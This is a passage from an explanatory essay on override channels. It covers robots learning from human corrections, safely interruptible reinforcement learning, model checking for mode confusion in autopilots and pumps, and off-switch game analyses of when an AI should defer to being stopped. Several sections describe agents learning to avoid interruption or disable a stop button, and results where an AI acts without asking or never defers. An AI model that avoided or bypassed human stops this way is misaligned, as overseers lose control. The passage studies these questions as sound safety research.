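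The robot converts β into a probability that its features can explain the correction. The lower the probability, the less the robot updates its goal, so it learns as usual when the probability is near 1 and keeps its old goal when it is near 0. The researchers calibrated this conversion using corrections from people they had told what to aim for, so they knew which corrections the robot could explain. In the upright-cup demonstration, this method greatly reduced the unintended learning, and the arm moved smoothly.

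The same reasoning can cover accidents. In the example with β = 3, suppose there is an even chance that the contact is unrelated to the cup's height, and that an unrelated contact would push the arm down half the time whatever the person wants. One push then raises the probability of "keep it low" from 10% to 23%, instead of 69%.

The weakness of this approach is that a real correction looks like noise when it concerns something the robot can't represent. Suppose a person keeps pushing the arm away from a sleeping cat, and the robot has no feature for cats. Each push looks inefficient, so the robot learns almost nothing from it. This keeps the robot from learning something false, but also from learning to avoid the cat.

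Giving the robot more features causes the opposite problem. With enough features, it can usually find some goal that explains a push fairly well, and it may treat the remaining mismatch as slight clumsiness by the person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only much more input can resolve it, because eventually no single wrong goal will explain all of a person's corrections.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot can't explain a correction, it could stop and ask if it is working jointly with someone, while an assistive robot might dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it is risky. If the person is pushing the arm away from a cat, a robot that dismisses the push misses an override, and it is most likely to do so when it understands the situation least. It seems safer for a robot with low confidence to learn less from the push but yield just as readily. If unexplained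 pushes keep happening in the same place, the robot should ask about them, since accidents are less likely to recur in one place.

### Interruptions that should teach nothing

In other cases, learning from an override is the problem. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), consider reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, working outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

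The person was protecting the robot from the rain, not criticising its work. A more capable learner might find other ways to avoid losing reward, such as disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong therefore want a robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, which they call safe interruptibility. *AI Safety Gridworlds (2017)* says the agent should neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

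They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own choice of action, instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether it distorts learning then depends on how the algorithm evaluates the next step. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move their estimate towards a target:

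Q-learning: reward + γ · (value of the best action in the next situation)

Sarsa: reward + γ · (value of the action actually taken in the next situation)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the robot to stop, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action the robot could have taken. Sarsa uses the value of the forced stop, so the robot learns to assign lower values to situations in which people interrupt it.

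Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a small example in which γ is 0.5. An agent can stay where it is and get a reward of 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8 in total. It can also move back and forth between two places and get 1 at every step, worth 2 in total. But in the second place, an interruption may force it to take an action that gives no reward. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay put and never enters the second place. Q-learning still learns that moving is worth 2 and keeps moving between the two places.

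A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists both Sarsa and policy gradient, one such method, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2017)* extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together.

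The guarantee for Q-learning also requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, which it can't do if people always stop it in the same place. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the stop button fail at random during learning, less and less often as time goes on. Under one schedule they prove sufficient, a press fails with probability c/ln t after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows the agent's exploration. These built-in failures may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a machine that could hurt someone, each one is a missed override.

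### When an override should teach

The two approaches seem to give opposite advice because they start from different assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has specified the right reward, so an interruption gives the robot no new information about the task. Losey and colleagues assume that the robot has the wrong goal and that the person knows the right one. The robot should therefore learn from an override when its goal is the likely reason for it. When the reason is something else, such as rain or a lunch break, the robot should stop without changing its goal.

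A robot often can't tell which of these applies, but the form of the override gives some indication. A push has a direction, so it suggests an alternative to what the robot was doing. Pressing a stop button shows only that someone wanted the robot to stop. The robot may well guess the reason wrong, so it should learn little from a bare stop unless the person explains it or it happens repeatedly in similar circumstances.

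A stop can safely change a robot's estimate of what people want, but it shouldn't count as a penalty that the robot tries to avoid. Suppose someone stops the robot whenever it carries coffee over a laptop. It could learn that the person doesn't want coffee near the laptop, or that it loses reward when this person is near the button. Both lessons fit the evidence, and both may keep the coffee away from the laptop for a while. But a robot that has learned the second lesson can also avoid losing reward by working when the person is out of the room.

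The robot also has more time to learn than to respond. It has to yield or stop within a fraction of a second, usually before it can know why someone touched it. It can revise its goal later, after more pushes or after asking the person, and it can undo a mistaken revision. So it can respond to weak evidence but require strong evidence before it learns. It should also show people what it has learned, because each revision changes how it will behave, and someone who bumped into it without noticing won't expect a change.

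## How can mode confusion be found before anyone uses the machine?

The A300's go-around mode and Tesla's Autopilot had already been involved in crashes by the time investigators worked out how they confused people. Manufacturers test new designs on pilots and drivers, but a trial lasts a limited number of hours and may never produce the dangerous sequence of events. Model checking searches every reachable state of a formal model, so it covers every sequence the model allows. To build that model, however, an engineer has to simplify the machine and write down what its user believes.

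### Running the machine and the user side by side

The engineer first describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. A simplified Tesla with the two-step setting has three states: off, speed control only, and speed control with steering. Switching everything on moves it from the off state to speed control with steering. A firm push on the steering wheel then moves it to speed control only, and pressing the brake switches off whatever is on.

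The engineer also builds a user model, which describes the driver's beliefs in the same form. If the driver thinks that a firm push switches everything off, the user model has the same events as the car, but a push leads to "off".

The software starts both descriptions in "off" and applies the same events to each. After the driver switches everything on, the two still agree. After a push, the car has speed control on but the user model is in "off", so the driver expects the car to slow down, but it keeps going.

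An unnoticed bump, like those suspected in the Tesla crashes, changes the car's state but leaves the user model in speed control with steering.

With more states, the software keeps a list of the pairs it has reached, each made up of a machine state and a user state. It takes a pair, tries every possible event, and adds any new pair to the list. If a pair breaks the engineer's rule, the software stops and prints the sequence of events that led there, called a counterexample. If it runs out of new pairs, no sequence of events of any length can break the rule in that model. The search has to end because three machine states and three user states can form only nine pairs.

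Rushby recommends model checking in addition to experiments with people, partly because it can start earlier and costs less. He accepts that a test pilot represents a line pilot far better than a user model with three states does. But he argues from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols that searching a simplified model completely tends to uncover more faults than testing part of the real system.

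### "Oops, it didn't arm"

Rushby tried the method on a surprise that had already happened in a simulator. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and a researcher named Palmer described five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its altitude.

In one of them, air traffic control had cleared the crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the selected height. He also set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched the autopilot to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began levelling off for 5,000 feet by itself. This disarmed altitude capture, because the levelling-off mode now performed that function.

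A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode, and because capture was disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with an altitude warning sounding.

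The captain turned a wheel to correct the climb rate the automation was using. The autopilot registered his correction, but the turn also cancelled the limit on how high the aircraft would climb, which he did not intend. A second earlier, the same turn would have changed only the climb rate. Researchers call this the "kill-the-capture" surprise.

Rushby's model of the autopilot has two variables. One is the pitch mode, which can be vertical speed, constant airspeed, levelling off or altitude hold. The other is whether capture is armed. He left out the altitude, the speed and the dial settings because the fault concerns only changes of mode.

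For the user model, he assumed that a pilot thinks of the pitch mode as controlling how the aircraft climbs, and of capture as controlling whether the climb has a limit. In this model, the pilot expects capture, once armed, to stay on until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot cancels it. The model needs a single variable, which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. The pilot may well know that a levelling-off mode exists, but has no reason to treat it as more than the way capture works.

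| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, constant airspeed or altitude hold | Pitch mode changes to the one selected | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture switches between armed and disarmed | Switches between yes and no |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | If capture is armed, pitch mode changes to levelling off and capture disarms | None |
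| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | If levelling off or armed, pitch mode changes to altitude hold and capture disarms | Changes to no |

The aircraft will stop at the selected altitude if capture is armed or if it is already levelling off. The rule to check is therefore

pilot expects a limit = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is levelling off)

The two sides must be either both true or both false in every reachable state. Rushby checked this with Murφ, a Stanford University program that explores states as described above. It found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer.

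| Step | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The third row still satisfies the rule because the aircraft is levelling off, but the fourth breaks it. These are the events from the simulator, except for the captain's switch to constant airspeed, which doesn't affect the outcome.

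The model also deliberately allows events that can't happen, such as reaching the selected altitude before getting near it. If a model with these extra behaviours has no fault of this kind, a more realistic one with fewer behaviours has none either. The extra behaviours occasionally cause a false alarm, and the engineer adds detail only when one occurs.

### What happened to the repairs

Leveson and Palmer had already found the kill-the-capture problem by examining a formal specification by hand. They had proposed keeping capture armed during levelling off and disarming it only when the autopilot entered altitude hold. Rushby added this repair to his model and ran the search again.

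It found a new disagreement. The pilot arms capture, then temporarily selects altitude hold during the climb. Under the repair, entering altitude hold disarms capture, even though the aircraft is still far from the selected altitude and the pilot still expects the limit to apply. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this, although they warned that their repair might interfere with other things the autopilot was supposed to do.

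Rushby changed the model so that altitude hold suspends capture without disarming it. A third search found another disagreement. The pilot arms capture, the aircraft starts levelling off, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. Capture disarms, as the display would confirm, and the pilot no longer expects a limit, but the aircraft carries on levelling off at the old altitude. This is a missed override, since the aircraft doesn't carry out the pilot's deliberate command.

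He saw no obvious best answer, so for simplicity he made the autopilot ignore the capture button during levelling off. The fourth search found no errors. The two autopilot variables and the pilot's expectation can combine in 16 ways. The search could reach only seven of these, and the rule held in all seven.

This last repair is less satisfactory than the clean result suggests. Ignoring the button removes the disagreement only if the pilot knows that the button does nothing during levelling off. In Rushby's model, an ignored press changes neither the autopilot nor the pilot's expectation, but a real pilot who assumed that the press had worked would be as wrong as before. The repaired user model also has to include the levelling-off mode, which the original didn't need. To cancel the limit, the pilot would have to select another pitch mode and then press the button, possibly before the autopilot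 started levelling off again. Leveson and Palmer had warned that a repair might cause such rapid switching back and forth.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can flip the pilot's expectation at any moment. This produced many violations. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The search now compared the two descriptions only after each of the pilot's actions, when a wrong expectation matters most. It found no errors.

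The simulator already had such a cue, because the display that showed capture as armed went blank when levelling off began. A pilot who checked it before touching the wheel would have known that capture was off. The captain had a tenth of a second to check. Rushby's model doesn't represent how long things take, so it can't distinguish a pilot who had a minute to look from one who had no time.

Each of these searches took a quarter of a second or less, so an engineer can try a repair, find what it breaks and try another within minutes. It is less clear how much the searches reveal about the real MD-88, because Rushby writes that he has "no idea" whether his model matches the real autopilot, and he knew about the original surprise before he built the model. The later faults are better evidence for the method because he wasn't looking for them, but they were in repairs that existed only on paper.

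### Does the display show enough?

A search that finds no mode confusion rules it out only for the user model tested. If the search does find confusion, the engineer doesn't yet know whether a better manual would solve the problem or whether the machine's display leaves out information that no manual could make up for. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann (2002) developed a test for whether an interface gives operators enough information to do a particular task.

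The analyst first groups the machine's states into classes that the operator has to tell apart for the task. States in the same class can differ internally if the difference never matters to the operator. The analyst then runs the machine and the user model together and looks for three kinds of fault.

- In an error state, the machine is in one class and the user model is in another.
- In a blocking state, the operator can trigger a change in the machine that the user model doesn't include.
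- In an augmenting state, the user model includes an action that the machine won't carry out.

In an override channel, an augmenting state can lead to a missed override. The phone that did not put the emergency operator on hold had such a state, and so did the A300 at Nagoya, where the first officer's trim switch did nothing while the autopilots were on. A blocking state can lead to a false trigger, because people can't guard against an effect they don't know about.

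One of Degani and Heymann's examples is a three-speed vehicle transmission. An invented, simplified version has three internal states in low gear and switches between them automatically as the vehicle's speed changes. The driver changes gear with a lever.

| Internal state | Gear | Pushing the lever up leads to |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Low | Medium |
| L2 | Low | Medium |
| L3 | Low | High |
| M | Medium | High |
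| H | High | No change |

The driver must know which gear the vehicle is in and which comes next, but the dashboard shows only "low", "medium" or "high". The obvious user model has three states, with the lever moving up one gear at a time. The search quickly finds a sequence in which this model fails. The transmission moves from L1 through L2 to L3 while the dashboard still shows "low", and when the driver then pushes the lever up, expecting medium, the vehicle shifts into high.

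L1 and L3 look identical from the driver's seat, so explaining all this in the manual wouldn't help. The designer can either add a light that comes on in L3 or change the transmission so that pushing the lever up from L3 leads to medium. The second is probably better, since it gives the driver nothing extra to watch.

Heymann and Degani later turned the test into a procedure for designing interfaces. As Bolton and colleagues describe it, the procedure combines states within each class wherever this creates no inconsistency, leaving the information the operator needs. In the transmission, L1 and L2 can be combined because both are in low gear and the lever does the same thing in each. L3 has to stay separate, so the result has four states instead of five. The display has to show when the transmission enters L3, but it doesn't have to show the change from L1 to L2.

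*Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* also presents Degani and Heymann's work as a way to both analyse and generate interfaces. The test still depends on the analyst's choice of classes. An analyst who didn't realise that a driver must notice "steering off, speed control on" would put it in the same class as full Autopilot, and the search would find nothing wrong.

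### Full control

Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), later joined by Giannakopoulou and Feary, avoided the need for these classes. They divide everything that happens into commands, which the operator gives, observations, which the machine produces and the operator can notice, and hidden internal changes. A user model gives the operator "full control" if two conditions hold after every sequence of commands and observations that the machine and the user model can both follow:

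C(machine) = C(user) and O(machine) ⊆ O(user)

C stands for the commands possible at that point, and O for the observations. The first condition means the operator always knows exactly which commands the machine will accept. The second means the machine never produces an observation that the operator thought impossible.

The conditions differ because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Being prepared for a warning that never comes does the operator little harm. But a command that the operator wrongly thinks is available may fail when needed, and the operator can't use an available command without knowing about it.

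For some machines, no user model can give full control. Suppose "stop" sometimes fails during an internal maintenance routine that the machine doesn't display. The user can then see the same history whether or not "stop" will work, so any user model will be wrong in one of the two cases. The designer must either display the routine or make "stop" work during it. The telephone is different because callers know when they have dialled the emergency number, so a slightly larger user model would be enough if someone taught it to them.

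Full control also doesn't guarantee that the operator can predict what a command will do. If the dashboard in the transmission example shows each new gear before the lever can move again, a user model in which a push from low "may lead to medium or high" satisfies both conditions. The driver always knows after a push what the lever can do next, but can't predict which gear the push will select. That could be acceptable in a car park, but it would be a poor property for the control that takes an aircraft out of a descent. A designer who needs predictable commands should therefore still state the classes that matter.

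Combéfis and Pecheur showed how software can merge machine states whose differences never matter to the operator, producing the smallest user model that gives full control. The later work produces this model with a learning algorithm, which builds a candidate from queries about the machine's behaviour and revises it whenever a check finds a counterexample.

The smallest adequate model is useful even if no operator ever sees it, because it shows the least that an operator has to keep track of. Rushby suggests treating a machine as too complex if this model has many states. He also proposes comparing a user model of one aircraft with the behaviour of another, to find what pilots must unlearn when they change types. Such a comparison might have helped the captain at Nagoya, who had flown Boeing 747s.

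### Searching for risky features

Engineers can look for likely causes of mode confusion without writing a user model. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues compiled a list of design features that tend to cause it, which had about 15 entries when Rushby wrote. The list includes mode changes that the operator didn't command, commands with side effects, inputs that do different things in different situations, limits on the operator's authority, and missing feedback. The MD-88's switch into its levelling-off mode is an uncommanded change with a side effect.

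Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) showed that software can find such features. They examined a simplified model of a flight guidance system's modes, using both a model checker and a theorem prover, a program that helps an expert construct a mathematical proof. According to the review by Bolton and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues showed how to detect every kind of feature on the review's version of Leveson's list.

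Campos and Harrison ran such a check on an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. They identified three messages on the top line of the pump's screen that meant it was delivering medicine, then checked whether one of them was on the screen whenever the pump was delivering, and at no other time. The check failed because pressing a function key while the pump was running replaced the message with a different one. A nurse could then look at a working pump and find no sign that it was delivering anything.

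Such checks take less effort than comparing two models, and they scale better. But a violation shows only that the design has a feature associated with confusion. Many good machines, such as thermostats, change modes without a command, so somebody still has to decide which violations matter.

### When the machine is too large to search

Rushby's model had seven reachable states, and real machines have far more. The number multiplies with every added variable, a problem called state explosion. Five settings with 100,000 possible values each have 10^25 combinations. Model checkers store large sets of states in compact diagrams instead of listing each state, but even the diagrams can become too large.

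In *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, Bolton and Bass modeled a pump that lets patients give themselves pain medication within limits. The pump has only eight buttons, a key lock and a small screen, but their first model was too large to check on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Converting it into the model checker's diagrams took more than 24 hours, and the search then ran out of memory.

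They made the model smaller in several steps. Some changes only made the numbers easier to convert, such as storing decimals as whole numbers ten times as large. Others removed parts of the pump:

- the choice of units, and all but a few of the possible prescriptions
- the security code and the steps for locking and unlocking
- the screen that goes blank after three seconds without input, and the alert that follows
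- the clearing of air from the tubing, and the patient's initial dose, including the operator's ability to end that dose by pressing the stop button twice.

The reduced model took 5.9 hours to check, including 5.4 hours to build the diagrams. The check itself was modest. Bolton and Bass used the software to try to prove that nobody could ever enter a prescription correctly and start treatment, and it found a counterexample in which somebody did.

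The features they had to remove from the model matter more for override channels than the running time. The double press on the stop button is an override that could clearly cause confusion, since a person in a hurry may press once and walk away. A blank screen in the middle of programming is also a likely source of mode confusion. Because they removed both features, no search of the model could have found a fault in either.

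Newer computers and software can handle larger models, but adding a single setting with 100,000 values multiplies the number of combinations by 100,000. A better remedy is to simplify the model to suit the question. Bolton and Bass blame much of their trouble on the pump's many numerical settings, and suggest that a device with more procedure and fewer numbers might have been manageable. Somebody who only wanted to check the stop button could leave the numbers out of the model, as Rushby left out the altitude. But this requires knowing in advance which parts might interact. On the MD-88, the fault arose from the interaction of two functions that a reasonable engineer might have modelled separately.

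Continuously varying quantities are another difficulty. When Bolton and colleagues published their review in 2013, the available techniques could handle at most about six of them. A team that included Rushby simplified these quantities and was able to reproduce a known problem with the speed protection of an older Airbus A320. Theorem provers don't have the same limits on size, but a trained expert has to guide each proof, so this method is less likely to reveal a fault that nobody anticipated.

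### Can anyone write down what an operator believes?

Even a small, accurate model of the machine has to be paired with a model of what the user believes about it, and those beliefs are hard to reduce to a list of states. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman, who observed that mental models are incomplete and unstable, lack firm boundaries, and are hard for people to "run" in their heads. Two pilots can believe different things about the same autopilot, and one pilot's beliefs can change within a week. A search that compares the autopilot with a single, tidy user model may therefore reveal little about either pilot.

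Rushby replies that he is trying to find faults in the machine, not to describe anyone's mind. He only needs a plausible expectation, such as one a pilot would form from the training material. If the autopilot violates it, the designers have something to fix, or at least to explain in training, even if a particular pilot doesn't hold exactly that belief.

The search is more informative when it finds a fault than when it doesn't. A counterexample is a list of events that somebody can try in a simulator, so if the user model is wrong, checking it wastes only an afternoon. A clean result shows only that the machine behaves as one imagined user would expect. Rushby describes his method as a search for faults, not a proof that there are none. A manufacturer that presented a clean search as evidence of safety would be claiming more than the method supports.

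Researchers have also tried to make user models more realistic. Crow, Javaux and Rushby discussed building them from questionnaires. Javaux started with everything an operator needs to know, then used a theory of how people learn without being taught to let the rarely used parts fade. The faded model led to mode confusion in an autopilot under rare conditions. This seems particularly relevant to override channels, because most people seldom use them, so their knowledge of them is likely to fade first.

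*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) replaces the handwritten user model with a learned one. The researchers run a simulated person in ACT-R, software that imitates human memory, attention and decision-making. A learning algorithm condenses the simulated person's behaviour into a model with a finite number of states. The software then searches for a strategy that lets the automation meet its goals with such a person. If there is none, the engineers refine the human model or change what the automation can do. They test any strategy they find against the full simulation, in case the condensed model left out something important.

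This gives a more detailed picture of the human than Rushby's single variable, and the extra test guards against oversimplifying it. The user model's accuracy now depends on ACT-R, though. If the simulated people never panic or rest a knee against the column, the learned model won't include those behaviors.

### Would less mode confusion mean fewer accidents?

A mismatch between a machine and a user model doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Pilots are confused about modes fairly often and usually recover, as the MD-88 captain did when the plane was 500 feet too high. Bolton and colleagues note that the searches described so far can find only conditions that might precede a failure. None of the studies they describe measured whether correcting an interface in this way led to fewer accidents.

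One response is to model what people do as well as what they believe, and to search for the accident directly. Bolton, Bass and their colleagues did this for a car with a simple cruise control. The driver in their model wants to travel at a certain speed, avoid merging traffic and stop at red lights. They checked whether the car could ever be at the junction on a red light without having stopped.

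Cruise control could carry a car through a red light. The driver reaches the desired speed and switches on cruise control. Another car merges, so the driver accelerates to get ahead of it and stays at the higher speed. Then the light turns red, and the driver takes their foot off the accelerator. The car slows only to the speed set in the cruise control and continues through the junction.

The driver had overridden the cruise control with the accelerator, and the system resumed when they released the pedal, as UN Regulation No. 171 allows driver assistance systems to do. The search found a situation in which the driver doesn't want this. It doesn't show how often drivers would be surprised, and most would presumably brake once they noticed that the car had stopped slowing down. But the four steps are specific enough to reproduce in a driving simulator, whereas a general trial might run for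 weeks before a driver happened to go through them.

Bolton and colleagues recommend this combination in general. The search covers rare sequences that would take too long to find by experiment, and an experiment then shows whether real people fall into them. Combining the two also eases the problem of size, because the model can be cruder if people will check its results.

The same approach can account for users' mistakes. Software can insert errors, such as skipped or repeated steps, into a model of the correct procedure, up to a maximum number that the analyst sets. Bolton and his co-workers found problems with a radiation therapy machine and a pain pump this way. Each additional error enlarges the search, so the maximum has to stay low.

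A designer choosing an override threshold also needs to know how often each kind of error occurs. In *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, Bolton, Zheng and Kang add these probabilities to the formal model. But reliable figures are hard to find, especially for accidental inputs that cause no harm.

### Automating the modelling

If most of the work is in writing the models, language models might reduce it. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a study of software that steers a car directly from camera images, cites a project in which language models help turn descriptions of chains of events in driving software into formal models. Engineers use these formal models to validate automatically generated components. The project concerns the software's behaviour, not what the driver believes.

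To extend this to mode confusion, one would derive the machine's model from its code and the user model from the owner's manual, then compare the two. More than twenty years ago, Rushby suggested checking instruction manuals against machines, but someone would have had to do all the translation by hand. If the check took little work, it could run after every software update, which would suit cars whose controls change overnight, and perhaps AI agents too.

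An automatically written model can be wrong, and the search won't reveal the mistake. The risk is greatest when the same language model describes both the machine and the user's understanding of it. If both descriptions contain the same mistake about what a button does, they will match and the search will report no errors. Deriving the descriptions from separate sources and replaying some of the resulting event sequences on the real machine would catch at least some of these mistakes.

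Better search software would not remove the problem. *Testing Between the Test Cases* says that the main limit on formal methods for automated driving is the model of the disturbances a car may meet, not the program that does the proving. For an override channel, the disturbances include everything a person might do to the controls, on purpose or by accident, and a search can cover only those that somebody has put in the model.

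## Should an AI ever treat an order to stop as a mistake?

An autopilot disengages when the pilot pushes the controls harder than a set threshold. An AI system that can assess its own plans could also consider whether the person is right to stop it. If it expects stopping to do harm, or suspects that someone pressed the key by accident, carrying on might lead to a better outcome. Researchers disagree about whether to build systems that reason this way, and much of the disagreement goes back to a simple mathematical game.

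### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering a single action. The action has some value U for a human, which may be positive or negative. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability for each possible value. The robot's sole aim is to achieve as much value for the human as it can. It moves first and has three options:

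- Act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer. The robot announces the action and waits. The human either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the human always decides correctly. Deferring then yields U whenever U is positive and 0 whenever it is negative, so it can never turn out worse than acting or switching off. Compared with acting, it avoids the losses from a bad action. Compared with switching off, it keeps the gains from a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is the smaller of these two amounts:

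advantage = min(P(good) · average gain, P(bad) · average loss)

The advantage is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the robot is certain either way, one of the two amounts is zero and the advantage disappears.

In an invented example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 7 on average, because the human blocks every bad case.

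The argument works only if the stop depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human at the switch with lightning, which strikes whether the action is good or bad. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 in the example, and the robot would do better to act at once.

### Adding noise to the channel

Real channels fall somewhere between a perfect human and lightning. A button sticks, a speech recogniser mishears, or the person makes a mistake. Suppose that with probability e the AI receives the opposite of the correct answer. In the same illustration,

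value of deferring = 0.7 · (1 − e) · 10 − 0.3 · e · 20 = 7 − 13e

Acting is still worth 1, so deferring is better until e reaches 6/13, or about 0.46. That is close to 0.5, where the answers would carry no information, so the AI should defer even when the channel is very unreliable.

A more confident AI should tolerate much less noise:

| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins while e is below |
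|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

Noise in stop orders weakens an AI's reason to defer to them, most of all when the AI confidently expects the human to approve its action. It then has little to gain by asking, and even a few mistaken stops lose more value than the correct ones save.

The single rate e combines two failures, false triggers (rate f) and missed overrides (rate m). Deferring at 0.7 is then worth 7(1 − f) − 6m. Only false triggers can make asking worse than acting, because a missed override leaves the AI doing what it would have done without asking. For the person at the button, a missed override is often the more dangerous error, but an engineer who wants a confident AI to keep deferring has to reduce false triggers.

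People's mistakes also follow a different pattern from a faulty button's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake:

P(human allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a larger β means a less reliable person, whereas in the robot-arm studies it means a more reliable one. With β = 5, this person wrongly stops the +10 action about 12% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only about 2% of the time. This drop in errors as the stakes rise doesn't apply to accidental button presses.

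When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the researchers obtain an exact result:

advantage = σ² · S − |μ| · C

S measures how steeply the chance of permission rises with U, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value that the human's judgement adds, and the second is the loss that random interference, such as lightning, would cause. If the channel flips a tenth of the answers at random, S falls by a fifth, and C rises if the human would otherwise have overruled the robot less than half the time.

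Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dispense with the bell curve and the particular pattern of mistakes. They need only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain, the average loss, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. Their calculation implies that acting beats deferring when

P(good) · P(wrong stop if good) · average gain > P(bad) · P(right stop if bad) · average loss

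The left side is the gain the AI expects to lose to wrong stops, and the right side is the loss it expects right stops to prevent. In the example, this becomes 7e > 6(1 − e), which gives 6/13 again. The formula treats mistakes about good actions as equally likely whether the gain is large or small, and likewise for bad actions. If people err mainly in close cases, deferring is worth more than the formula indicates.

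### When the human can't see what the AI sees

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a woman asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI has obtained some code and can see whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. She can't see this. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

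| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the result is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best joint policy, the AI sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human, even though it shares her aims and neither of them has made an error.

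Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more about her own computer can make the AI defer to her less. In one variant, her computer may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she sees only the first digit, the AI should always ask before running code. If she sees the full number, the best policy has the AI run one type of code without asking, which raises the average value from 1 to 1.33. When the AI does ask, she can infer which type of code it has, and she can use that information better because she knows her exact version. Giving the AI less information, or letting it send a short message before it decides, can also make it defer less.

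If the human knows everything the AI has observed, or the AI can tell her all of it, then always deferring to her is one of the best policies. In the file example, the AI would only need to tell her which code it has. The human could then refuse both harmful combinations, and the average value would rise to 2. An AI that has read a million lines of code can't pass on everything it has seen, but a good summary may be enough for a particular decision.

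These policies maximise expected value, but a designer may have other goals too. Someone could reasonably choose the policy worth 1 over the one worth 1.75 because it keeps the human in charge. In this game, that choice lowers expected value by 0.75 per decision.

### Learning from an imperfect human

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the AI learns what the human wants. The human first sends the AI a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The AI fits a statistical model to these choices and then acts, does nothing or defers to her. She sometimes chooses the option she likes less, both in the choices she sends and when the AI defers to her.

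| | AI is certain of her preferences | AI is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on how uncertain the AI is and how often she errs |

So when the human is imperfect, an AI must be uncertain about her preferences to defer to her, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. An AI that kept only its best estimate of her preferences, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

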